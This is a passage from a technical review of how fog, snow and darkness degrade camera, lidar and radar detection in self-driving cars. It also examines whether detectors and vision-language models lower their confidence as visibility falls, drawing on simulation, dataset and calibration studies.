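Measuring how detection falls as fog thickens requires the same scene at several known fog densities, which real weather doesn't provide. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, rendering every scene in clear air and in fog with visibility ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 metres at the 5% threshold. They trained a standard camera detector on clear images and tested it on 7,188 frames at each density. For comparison, they trained a separate detector on each fog density.

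The table gives three measures. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| Visibility range | Recall, trained on clear images | Precision, trained on clear images | mAP, trained on clear images | mAP, trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.623 | 0.808 | 0.692 | – |
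| 165 m | 0.558 | 0.818 | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.440 | 0.775 | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.253 | 0.689 | 0.272 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images missed 38% of vehicles in clear air and 75% in the densest fog. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, fell much less, from 81% in clear air to 78% at 100 metres of visibility, where it missed more than half of the vehicles. An engineer who checked only the objects it reported would therefore notice little change.

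Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss. The images therefore still contained information about most of the missed vehicles, but the detector had not learned to use it, so much of its uncertainty was epistemic. Panwar and colleagues attribute the slight improvement over clear air to fog also hiding distracting background. Their labels stop at 100 metres, so light and moderate fog hid no labelled vehicle completely. At 50 metres of visibility, some information is lost and training cannot recover it. Simulated images may also preserve faint contrasts that noise in a real camera would hide.

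Software that removes haze before detection helped less, recovering a third to a half of the loss. An image that looks clear to a person can still lack details a detector needs. A neural network that Panwar and colleagues had tuned to restore the clear image produced pictures by far the closest to the clear originals, but the detector did no better on them than on pictures from a simple 2009 method that needs no training.

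### What synthetic fog gets wrong

Training on synthetic fog did not improve detection in real fog in a test by Mohamed and Huang. They trained detectors on 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, using either the original clear images or versions with synthetic fog. They then tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, a collection that covers about 10,000 km of driving in natural fog and snow. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on a single density of synthetic fog and 0.059 for the one trained on a mixture of densities.

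All three scores are very low, partly because the real images also came from different cameras and places. Training on about 70% of the real foggy images and testing on a held-out part gave a score of 0.255. Training on synthetic fog first, then on the real images, raised the score to 0.267 at best but lowered it at the standard training settings.

Some faults in simulated fog come from how it is calculated. Koschmieder's law needs a distance for every pixel, but lidar cannot measure the distance to the sky. One program that fills in missing distances placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which left the background too clear. Other methods take the fog's colour from a blue sky and tint the whole scene, whereas the average colour in more than 2,000 real daytime images was close to neutral grey. Mohamed and Huang corrected both faults, and 22 volunteers preferred their images to an older set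 in 93% of comparisons. When they tested the colour correction separately, it produced no measurable gain in detection.

The basic formula also assumes that fog is equally dense throughout the scene, but real fog is often patchy. It uses a single brightness for the fog, which suits an overcast day better than a street at night, where every lamp has its own halo. It adds no drops to the lens and leaves traffic as it would be on a clear day, although fewer people go out in thick fog.

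Researchers still use synthetic fog because real recordings are seldom labelled with the visibility. *Seeing Through Fog* contains recordings of whatever weather its drivers met, without visibility measurements in metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives this lack of labels as its reason for simulating fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. FogDrive's results are therefore stronger evidence that detection falls as fog thickens than they are evidence of the miss rate on any real road.

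### Lidar: weak echoes and false ones

A lidar's infrared pulse passes through the fog twice, out and back, so the fraction of its light that survives is exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. In FogDrive's densest fog, α is 0.06 per metre. An echo from 25 metres has 5% of the strength it would have in clear air, and an echo from 50 metres has 0.25%.

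Droplets also reflect part of each pulse straight back to the sensor. This backscatter is strongest at close range. Most lidars report only the strongest peak in the echo, or the strongest two or three. If the fog's peak is higher than that of a car ahead, the lidar reports a point in mid-air and discards the car's peak. Filtering out such false points prevents needless braking, but it does not recover the car's peak, and the resulting gap can be mistaken for open road.

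In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often lidars lose real echoes in this way. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park, blew machine-made fog in between, and recorded 7,527 frames with the full echo for each ray. Recordings of the same scenes without fog showed where the true echoes should be.

| Strength of the vehicle's echo, compared with clear air | Rays with the true echo among the three strongest peaks |
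|---|---|
| 70% or more | 87.1% |
| 40% to 70% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 34.9% |

In the thickest fog, a lidar that reported only the strongest peak would have kept the true echo for just 11.6% of rays. The target vehicles were no more than 20 metres away, less than the stopping distance at 50 km/h even on a dry road. Losing rays does not necessarily mean missing a vehicle, because a detector might still recognise a car from a third of its points, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results. Pedestrians reflect fewer rays than cars even without fog. The test used one purpose-built lidar and fog concentrated in front of the vehicles, so the percentages may differ for other sensors and for natural fog.

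Weather chambers can produce more even fog, but they are short. Mohamed and Huang mention a lidar model fitted to measurements in a 30-metre chamber, which is shorter than the distance of about 38 metres that a car at 50 km/h needs to stop on a wet road.

In FogDrive's simulated dense fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres, although its normal range was 120 metres, so Panwar and colleagues limited their lidar tests to 40 metres. For vehicles within that limit, a lidar-only detector trained on a mixture of fog densities scored 0.93 in light fog, 0.87 in moderate fog and 0.78 in dense fog. With a 1-second reaction time and a wet road, the stopping rule allows at most 48 km/h for a range of 36 metres. The safe speed is lower in practice, because a detector needs more than one or two stray points.

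### Radar: long waves and coarse pictures

Car radars use radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, too small to disturb these waves much. Lidar wavelengths are about a thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters lidar light strongly. Heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does because large raindrops are millimetres across. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, concludes that fog and smoke affect lidar the most and recommends radar to compensate. Radar also directly measures an object's speed along the line of sight.

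Radar's long waves make fine detail harder to resolve. In the K-Radar dataset (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), the radar has an angular resolution of 1 degree, compared with 0.18 degrees horizontally for the lidars on the same car. One degree spans about a metre at 60 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked van may merge with it in the radar data. Older car radars also do not measure height, which makes it hard to tell a stopped lorry from a bridge over the road. "4D" radar adds height, which raised the detection score from 40.1% to 47.4% in the K-Radar tests.

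Like lidars, many radars discard weak signals before any detector can use them. Paek and colleagues blame this step for radar's poor results on nuScenes, an earlier driving dataset, where the best lidar detector of the time scored 69.7% and the best radar detector 4.9%. A radar may therefore detect something ahead in fog without giving the software enough detail to identify it.

### Road tests in real weather

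K-Radar contains 35,000 frames from 58 drives in South Korea. Paek and colleagues trained two similar detectors, one on lidar and one on 4D radar, and scored each from 0 to 100 on how well it located saloon cars as seen from above.

| Weather | Lidar | 4D radar |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.6 | 58.5 |
| Overcast | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| Fog | 52.0 | 76.2 |
| Rain | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Sleet | 23.1 | 60.3 |
| Light snow | 51.6 | 57.6 |
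| Heavy snow | 30.8 | 56.6 |

Lidar lost about half its score in sleet and heavy snow, mainly because of buildup on the sensor. Sleet froze on its front surface, and heavy snow covered both the lidar and the front camera lens after five minutes of driving. Paek and colleagues suggest fitting wipers. A car with heated and wiped sensors might do much better, so these scores depend on the test car's equipment as well as the weather.

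Radar scored 76.2 in fog and 58.5 in normal weather, but the fog did not cause the higher score. The fog recordings came from mountain roads and roadside parking spaces in daytime, while the normal-weather recordings came from city streets, highways and a university campus, many of them at night. Comparing lidar with radar in the same weather is therefore more reliable than comparing scores across weather conditions.

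The labels may also favour radar. People labelled the cars mainly from the lidar data, and used the radar picture and a dashboard camera where the lidar had lost a car. Cars that were not visible in any of these got no label. Detectors were not penalised for missing them, so the scores in the worst weather are probably too high.

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many such tests use the same types of weather for training and testing. K-Radar's own split does so deliberately. A good score in sleet on these tests comes from a detector trained on sleet, so it does not show how well a car would detect objects when encountering sleet for the first time.

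These experiments also provide little evidence about how well sensors detect the people most at risk. The K-Radar scores above cover only saloon cars, FogDrive has no pedestrians or cyclists, and Ikeda and colleagues used parked vehicles. None gives the distance at which a car would detect a pedestrian in fog, which the stopping rule requires.

### The argument over cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relies on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as explaining that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Musk added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. In 2025 he also argued that lidar and radar can reduce safety when sensors conflict, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi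 itirafı*.

The worry about conflicting sensors is reasonable, because if the radar reports an obstacle that the camera does not, the software has to act on one of them. Always following the radar could make the car brake for bridges, but the radar is useless if the software always follows the camera. Cost also matters, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, maintains that cameras alone can provide safe, comfortable and cheap self-driving.

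Waymo takes the opposite view. The sixth generation of its system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable" and links their combination to the company's plans to expand into places with harsh winters. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", including in extreme weather. Both companies have built their businesses around their own designs, so outside measurements are better evidence than either company's statements.

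Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested what happens when one sensor degrades. They sorted K-Radar's recordings by the state of the camera image, which was clear in 21, partly obscured in 28 and completely obscured in nine. They added a camera to two existing detectors that combine lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. One version of each simply combined the data from all three sensors. Another first estimated how reliable each part of the camera image was and gave the unreliable parts less weight.

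| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Completely obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with weighted camera | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with weighted camera | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Musk is right that an extra sensor can make detection worse. Adding a blinded camera cut 3D-LRF's score by a third. But the harmful sensor here was the camera, and weighting removed nearly all of the harm while keeping the benefit of clear or partly clear images. The weighting worked only after Park and colleagues had trained it on images labelled as clean or obscured. When the network learned the weights from its detection score alone, L4DR did worse than with no weighting. A car with several sensors therefore needs a way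 to detect which one has failed, and a camera-only car needs the same ability to determine when to slow down.

Another test by Park and colleagues supports Waymo's position. They added lidar to two detectors that used cameras and radar, and both improved in every type of weather. The detectors' overall scores rose from 41.5 to 66.4 and from 46.7 to 64.9. Any conflict between the sensors lowered the scores by much less than the lidar raised them.

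FogDrive provides weaker evidence that radar helps. Adding radar to cameras and lidar raised the score by about 0.01 at each fog density, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog, where radar should have helped most. The simulated radar faced only forwards, so it covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles. Panwar and colleagues also deliberately left it unaffected by fog. The version with radar received more training, which could account for some of the small gain.

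Koschmieder's law applies to human eyes as well as to cameras. Ikeda and colleagues cite a US government estimate that fog contributes to about 40,000 crashes a year in the country. People can drive safely in fog if they slow down, and so could a camera-only car. DonanımHaber reports that Musk has acknowledged that detecting objects in low light is a main obstacle to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis, although he had earlier promoted images reconstructed from photon counts as proof of night vision.

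On balance, the measurements support using several kinds of sensor, because radar and lidar can supply information that a camera has lost. They do not include Tesla's software or show that a camera-only car must be dangerous. Such a car has a shorter detection range in fog, so it needs to drive more slowly.

### When one storm affects every sensor

The case for using several sensors is strongest if they fail at different times, but Park and colleagues' results show that they often fail together. L4DR's original version uses no camera, yet its score fell from 77.0 in recordings with a clear camera image to 59.0 in those where the image was completely obscured. The score for 3D-LRF fell from 68.8 to 38.8. The weather that obscured the camera image had also weakened the other sensors. The size of the drop is uncertain because the worst group had only nine recordings and each group covered different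 roads.

Radar's share of the drop is unclear. Paek and colleagues' radar-only detector did almost as well in heavy snow as in normal weather, but L4DR, which uses both radar and lidar, fell from 76.8 to 53.8. Park and colleagues required a closer match between the reported and true positions of each car, which is harder to achieve with coarse radar data. The combined network may also have learned to depend on lidar and failed to fall back on radar when the lidar iced over, in which case adding a sensor that works in snow does not guarantee that the whole system will work in snow.

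How much the sensors' failures overlap depends on the conditions. Darkness mainly affects the camera, since lidar and radar emit their own signals. Fog affects both the camera and the lidar, so in the majority vote that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, those two could outvote a radar that had detected a stopped van. Heavy snow can cover all three sensors. It also makes the road slippery, so a car that slowed only enough for the reduced visibility would still be going much too fast.

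## Experiments on whether machine confidence falls as visibility falls

Fog, snow and darkness make detection software miss more objects. A car could still drive safely if the software's confidence fell along with its accuracy, because the planner could then slow down. Researchers have tested whether confidence falls this way in object detectors, which give each reported object a confidence score, and in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Developers are exploring vision-language models for driving because they can interpret complex scenes. In most of the tests, confidence either stayed too high or gave no warning of the errors that mattered.

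### Calibration and error detection

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

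Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about foggy images and get 60 right.

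| | Confidence in the 60 right answers | Confidence in the 40 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 0.34 | 1 |

Model A gives all 100 of its answers 60% confidence and gets 60 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate the 40 wrong answers from the right ones. Model B also gets 60 right, but it is too doubtful about those, at 90% confidence, and far too confident in the wrong ones, at 70%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. Yet a planner could catch every one of Model B's errors by distrusting any answer below 80% confidence. Good calibration is therefore not enough for a car to decide when to slow down.

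### Object detectors in real bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear-day images and tested them on 3,134 real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers cars, buses, trucks and people.

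| Condition | ECE | Precision for people | Recall for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.021 | 75% | 55% |
| Fog | 0.019 | 72% | 45% |
| Rain | 0.016 | 72% | 42% |
| Snow | 0.016 | 81% | 47% |
| Night | 0.014 | 74% | 36% |

The detector had its lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at night, when it missed 64% of people. This is possible because ECE doesn't include missed objects. An engineer who monitored calibration would have seen a slight improvement at night, when the detector was most dangerous.

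Other designs did worse. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. DETR was already inaccurate in clear weather, so its poor calibration may be partly due to how Mahin and colleagues trained it.

Overall accuracy scores hardly changed in real fog, whereas Panwar and colleagues found heavy losses in simulated fog. The two results are hard to compare without visibility ranges for the real images. The clear and foggy images also came from different datasets, so the foggy scenes may have contained nearer or larger vehicles.

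In an earlier experiment, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) found a similar pattern of misses when they trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. It missed 58% of objects, but only 13% of the objects it reported were wrong. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), which describes this experiment, also cites a 2024 finding by Kuzucu and colleagues that common tests measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of detections. A detector can produce hundreds of boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them false. Including those boxes lowers the expected calibration error (ECE), although the planner never receives them.

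### Confidence as fog thickens

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured accuracy and confidence on the same photographs in progressively thicker fog. They used Koschmieder's law to add fog to 1,000 everyday photographs that contained a vehicle or an outdoor object. The visibility range, at the 2% contrast threshold, halved at each step from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. They drew a red box around one object after adding the fog, so the box stayed visible, and asked what was inside it. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

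The experiments covered five small, openly available vision-language models with 2 to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Internal confidence was the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. Stated confidence was the number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote when prompted to rate its confidence. In separate runs, a fifth option let the model decline to answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-2B.

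| Visibility range (2% threshold) | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "cannot tell" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
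| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

The five models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at visibility ranges between 12 and 16 metres. At 1.95 metres all of them did about as well as they would on a blank image, but four still had an average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84.

To measure the lag, Fauzan and Surya divided the visibility range at which accuracy fell halfway to chance by the range at which confidence did. For the four confident models, internal confidence never fell that far, so the researchers could report only a minimum ratio of 6.2. Thicker fog would probably not have closed the gap, because the four models' average confidence was still between 0.69 and 0.84 when they received a plain grey image with a red box on it.

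Internal confidence helped detect errors while the fog was thin. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the error-detection AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility range of 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, but 0.53, close to chance, at 1.95 metres. A confidence cut-off chosen in clear weather would therefore stop working as the fog thickened. At visibility ranges of 15.6 metres or less, the model was right in only 45% of the cases where its internal confidence was at least 90%, a figure that includes results from a simulated underwater test.

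SmolVLM2, the remaining model, was underconfident. Its confidence fell with its accuracy, but it was only 70% on clear photographs, where the model was right 85% of the time. A planner that relied on this score would slow down needlessly on clear days.

Asking for more caution didn't help. On 300 of the photographs, Fauzan and Surya told two models to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear. At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 96%, though its accuracy was 22%.

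### Letting a model decline to answer

The option to answer "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" worked much better than the confidence scores. At a visibility range of 7.8 metres, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. As visibility fell, its use rose at about the same point as accuracy dropped, or earlier. The models could therefore distinguish clear images from foggy ones, though their confidence scores barely reflected the difference.

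The result depended on the wording of the option. When it was "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B declined only 53% of the questions at 7.8 metres, though the other three confident models still declined 85% or more. SmolVLM2 chose "cannot tell" for 96% of the clear photographs, which makes the option useless for that model.

The form of the question mattered even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a car. On these questions, the four confident models chose "cannot tell" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog they answered "No" to almost everything, with an average internal confidence of at least 92%. This is worrying for driving because a detector's task is closer to a yes-or-no question about whether an object is present, and a confident "No" has the same effect on a planner as an empty road, even when the image contains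 no information.

The experiment has several limits. The fog was synthetic and uniform, and the models were small general-purpose ones, not trained specifically for driving. One model answered questions about only the first 600 photographs, and another about only the first 400. The experiment also did not compare the models with people. Larger models may behave differently.

The typical scene was only about 14 metres deep, by the software's estimate. A car 56 metres away would lose as much contrast as an object at 14 metres if the fog's visibility range were four times as long, so the halfway points of 12 to 16 metres do not mean that these models are reliable in thinner fog on a motorway. Fauzan and Surya found that a standard set of five fog levels, often used to test image software, corresponds to visibility ranges of only 55 to 110 metres on these photographs. Accuracy hardly changed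 at any of the five levels, so that test would have revealed no problem with the models.

### Driving questions under glare and fog

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five somewhat larger models, including two built for driving, DriveFusionQA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens blockage to driving images. One test used 1,117 questions about the objects around a car, such as how many there were or whether a certain kind was present. Glare was the most harmful condition for most of the models.

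| Model | Accuracy, original → glare | ECE, original → glare | AUROC, original → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% → 30% | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% → 37% | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.65 → 0.52 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% → 36% | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50% → 45% | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.55 |

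If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence was about 92% on the original images and 93% under glare, although its accuracy fell by 12 points.

Fog had a smaller effect, lowering the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by less than 2 points. But Mammen and colleagues simulated fog by laying a patchy haze over the whole picture, regardless of distance. Real fog hides distant objects first, so their test probably understates how much accuracy drops for those objects, which a fast-moving car most needs to detect.

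DriveFusionQA is a real example of a model that looks well calibrated but whose uncertainty score doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, it had the lowest ECE of the five models, at 0.135 on the original images and 0.112 in fog. Its AUROC was 0.49 in both, about chance level. The comparison with Model A is inexact because Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC from a separate uncertainty score, which also estimates how much an answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. A model can do well on theory questions by knowing the rules of the road, which may be why accuracy barely changed when the images got worse.

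Higher accuracy did not always come with better confidence estimates. Mammen and colleagues tried a technique that emphasises the parts of an image that a model weights most heavily. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the theory questions by about 7 points but worsened its calibration and AUROC.

### Recognising a poor view in real weather

A model could also judge visibility directly, without relying on the confidence of its other answers. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real drives from K-Radar. The models received the camera image and overhead views of the lidar and radar data. Some questions asked whether a particular sensor showed an object fully, partly or not at all. Others asked which object or area was most dangerous, whether a planned path was safe, and what to do when visibility was poor.

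| Model | Judging how well a sensor shows an object | Identifying the main risk | Judging whether a path is safe | Choosing a cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 53% | 54% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 68% | 72% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14% | 55% | 60% | 99.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 12% | 57% | 42% | 99.6% |

Guessing at random among the three visibility levels would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 did only a little better, and two of the models did much worse.

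Yan and colleagues interpret the high scores for cautious actions as evidence that the models recognise uncertainty. But a model that always chose the cautious option would also score highly if that option was usually correct. Alpamayo 1.5 chose well 99.6% of the time but judged visibility correctly in only 12% of cases, which suggests that its caution had little to do with what the sensors could detect and that a car driving this way might be slow in clear weather as well as in fog.

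Training on bad weather can improve a model's judgement of visibility. Yan and colleagues first trained a model on drives in normal weather. It then judged visibility correctly 65% of the time in normal weather, but only 38% in sleet and 37% in snow, so a developer cannot assume that a visibility monitor tested on clear days will work in a snowstorm. Further training on bad weather raised the model's accuracy to 67% in sleet and 63% in snow.

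Three of the AI models that Yan and colleagues tested had helped to draft or refine the labels and questions, so the answer key is not fully independent of the models. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did best among the models the team had not trained. People checked the questions against the sensor data, but some bias may remain.

### The stop-sign test

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether detectors became confident enough of a stop sign while a car still had room to stop. They simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), ran five detectors on the camera images, set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero, and averaged the five scores. The car passed the test if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping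 distance of 25.55 metres from the sign, and stayed above 0.75 from then on.

They ran 972 scenarios with different levels of cloud, rain, fog and sun, some with the sign partly hidden, and then 1,056 more with harsher weather and more obstructions. Fog and a low sun did more harm than the other weather settings. These are four of the failures they describe:

| Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | What happened next |
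|---|---|---|
| Rain at night, sign partly hidden by an ambulance | Close to 0 | Rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55, and reached 0.75 at about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, sign partly hidden by a tree | 0.70 | Passed 0.75 at 19.55 m, then fell, and stayed high only from about 8 m |
| Clear air, sun directly ahead, altered sign | 0.40 | Reached 0.82 at 19.55 m, then fell to 0.40 at 16.55 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | Reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 m |

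In most of these failures, the detector gave a real sign a low or unstable confidence score until the car was too close to stop comfortably. This differs from the overconfidence that Fauzan and Surya found, which is high confidence in a wrong answer. A low score leads to an overconfident decision only if the planner treats it as meaning the road is empty, as it will when a threshold has already removed the detection.

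The test is strict about detection scores. If four detectors score the sign at 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the car fails, although a planner with a lower threshold would have braked. But the test is lenient about stopping distance, because its figure of 25.55 metres assumes a dry road even in the scenarios with heavy rain. By NIST's formula, a car with poor grip on wet asphalt would need about 51 metres.

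Vassilev and colleagues describe selected failures, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. Their simulator also simplifies weather, and its fog settings are percentages that do not convert directly to metres of visibility. They confirmed some of the behaviour with a real car, but in that test the sign was blocked by a person standing in front of it, not by bad weather. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer to it than its stopping distance of about 19 metres.

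### Why estimates of doubt fail in new weather

The real-car test exposes a weakness of ensembles, which estimate doubt by comparing the outputs of several networks. Disagreement suggests that the answer depends on each network's design or training, which indicates epistemic uncertainty. If two of five detectors score a sign at 0.9 and 0.8 and the others miss it, the standard deviation is about 0.42, a clear warning. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be on an empty road. NIST's detectors had different designs, but all had learned from the same photographs. Networks that share a gap in their training can agree on a wrong answer, and when fog removes the object from the image, even a varied set of networks cannot recover it.

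Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, note that two common methods often struggle when new data differ greatly from the training data: ensembles, and Bayesian networks, which treat a network's parameters as uncertain. They tested an alternative on a small driverless racing car that had to classify the bend ahead. Their network could assign belief to a group of answers, such as "medium or hard left", instead of dividing it among single answers. It was right 76% of the time, against 68% for an ordinary network and 57% for a Bayesian one, and its uncertainty rose on confusing layouts of traffic cones. The car's software used that uncertainty to reduce speed. The confusing images showed fallen or badly placed cones, so the result does not establish that the method would work in fog.

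Evidential networks estimate how much evidence supports an answer as well as how likely it is. In a common version with two options, "vehicle" and "no vehicle", each option starts with a count of 1 and the network adds the evidence it finds. Uncertainty is the number of options divided by the total count. With no evidence, each option has a probability of 50% and the uncertainty is 2/2, or 1. With 98 units of evidence for "no vehicle", its probability is 99% and the uncertainty is 0.02. Thick fog should produce little evidence for either option, and so an uncertainty near 1, but the network learns what counts as evidence from its training images. If smooth grey areas in those images were usually empty road or sky, the network may treat fog as strong evidence that no vehicle is there.

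An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an image resembles the training data. It might measure the image's distance from stored training examples, or test how accurately a network trained on those examples can reconstruct the image. The reconstruction test can miss thick fog, because a nearly uniform image may be easy to reconstruct. If foggy images are added to the training data, the detector may then classify fog as familiar even when it hides a pedestrian.

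Engineers can also recalibrate a trained model by adjusting its confidence scores to match its accuracy on labelled images. Fauzan and Surya cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that this is not enough when the data change. Taylor and colleagues describe a more recent test on synthetic fog, in which recalibration nearly halved one measure of calibration error, but fog still made the detector less accurate at locating objects.

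### Conformal prediction and the price of fewer misses

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Taylor and colleagues applied a version of it to a finished camera detector. They measured the share of objects that the detector missed in each of n calibration images, then chose the highest threshold that met this condition:

n/(n + 1) × average miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

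Here α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 100 calibration images and an α of 20%, the average miss rate on those images must be at most 19.2%. The expected miss rate on a new image is then at most 20%, provided the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference.

A drive into fog breaks that condition, because every new image is foggy and few of the calibration images may be. In theory, the guarantee still holds if the permitted miss rate rises with the difference between the two sets of images, but nobody knows how large that difference is when a car has just entered fog. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) faced a similar problem with software that predicts from images whether a small self-driving car will stay safe. They explain that a fixed safety predictor often loses its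 calibration as the images change, so theirs adapts to new images without labels. But their adaptation method favours confident predictions, which could make matters worse if fog has removed the information that a prediction needs.

Taylor and colleagues tested their thresholds on real photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, with the limit on the miss rate (α) set at 20%. A single threshold for all the weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit for fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the images. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a planner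 to brake for each one.

Even a miss rate of 20% would be much too high for a car that relied on one image at a time. Lowering the threshold further would not solve the problem, because between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching detection at any threshold. The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate, so a low rate for nearby cars could offset a high one for distant pedestrians.

Taylor and colleagues then trained a second model on 21,831 ordinary driving images to estimate the probability that each detection was real. In the fog photographs, 17% of the detections with an estimated probability of about 9% were real. The model underestimated the probability that faint objects were real, so a planner using its estimates would have overestimated the probability that the road was clear.

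Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this with the camera alone, but their software could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

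## Simulated driving: does the vehicle slow down when it sees less?

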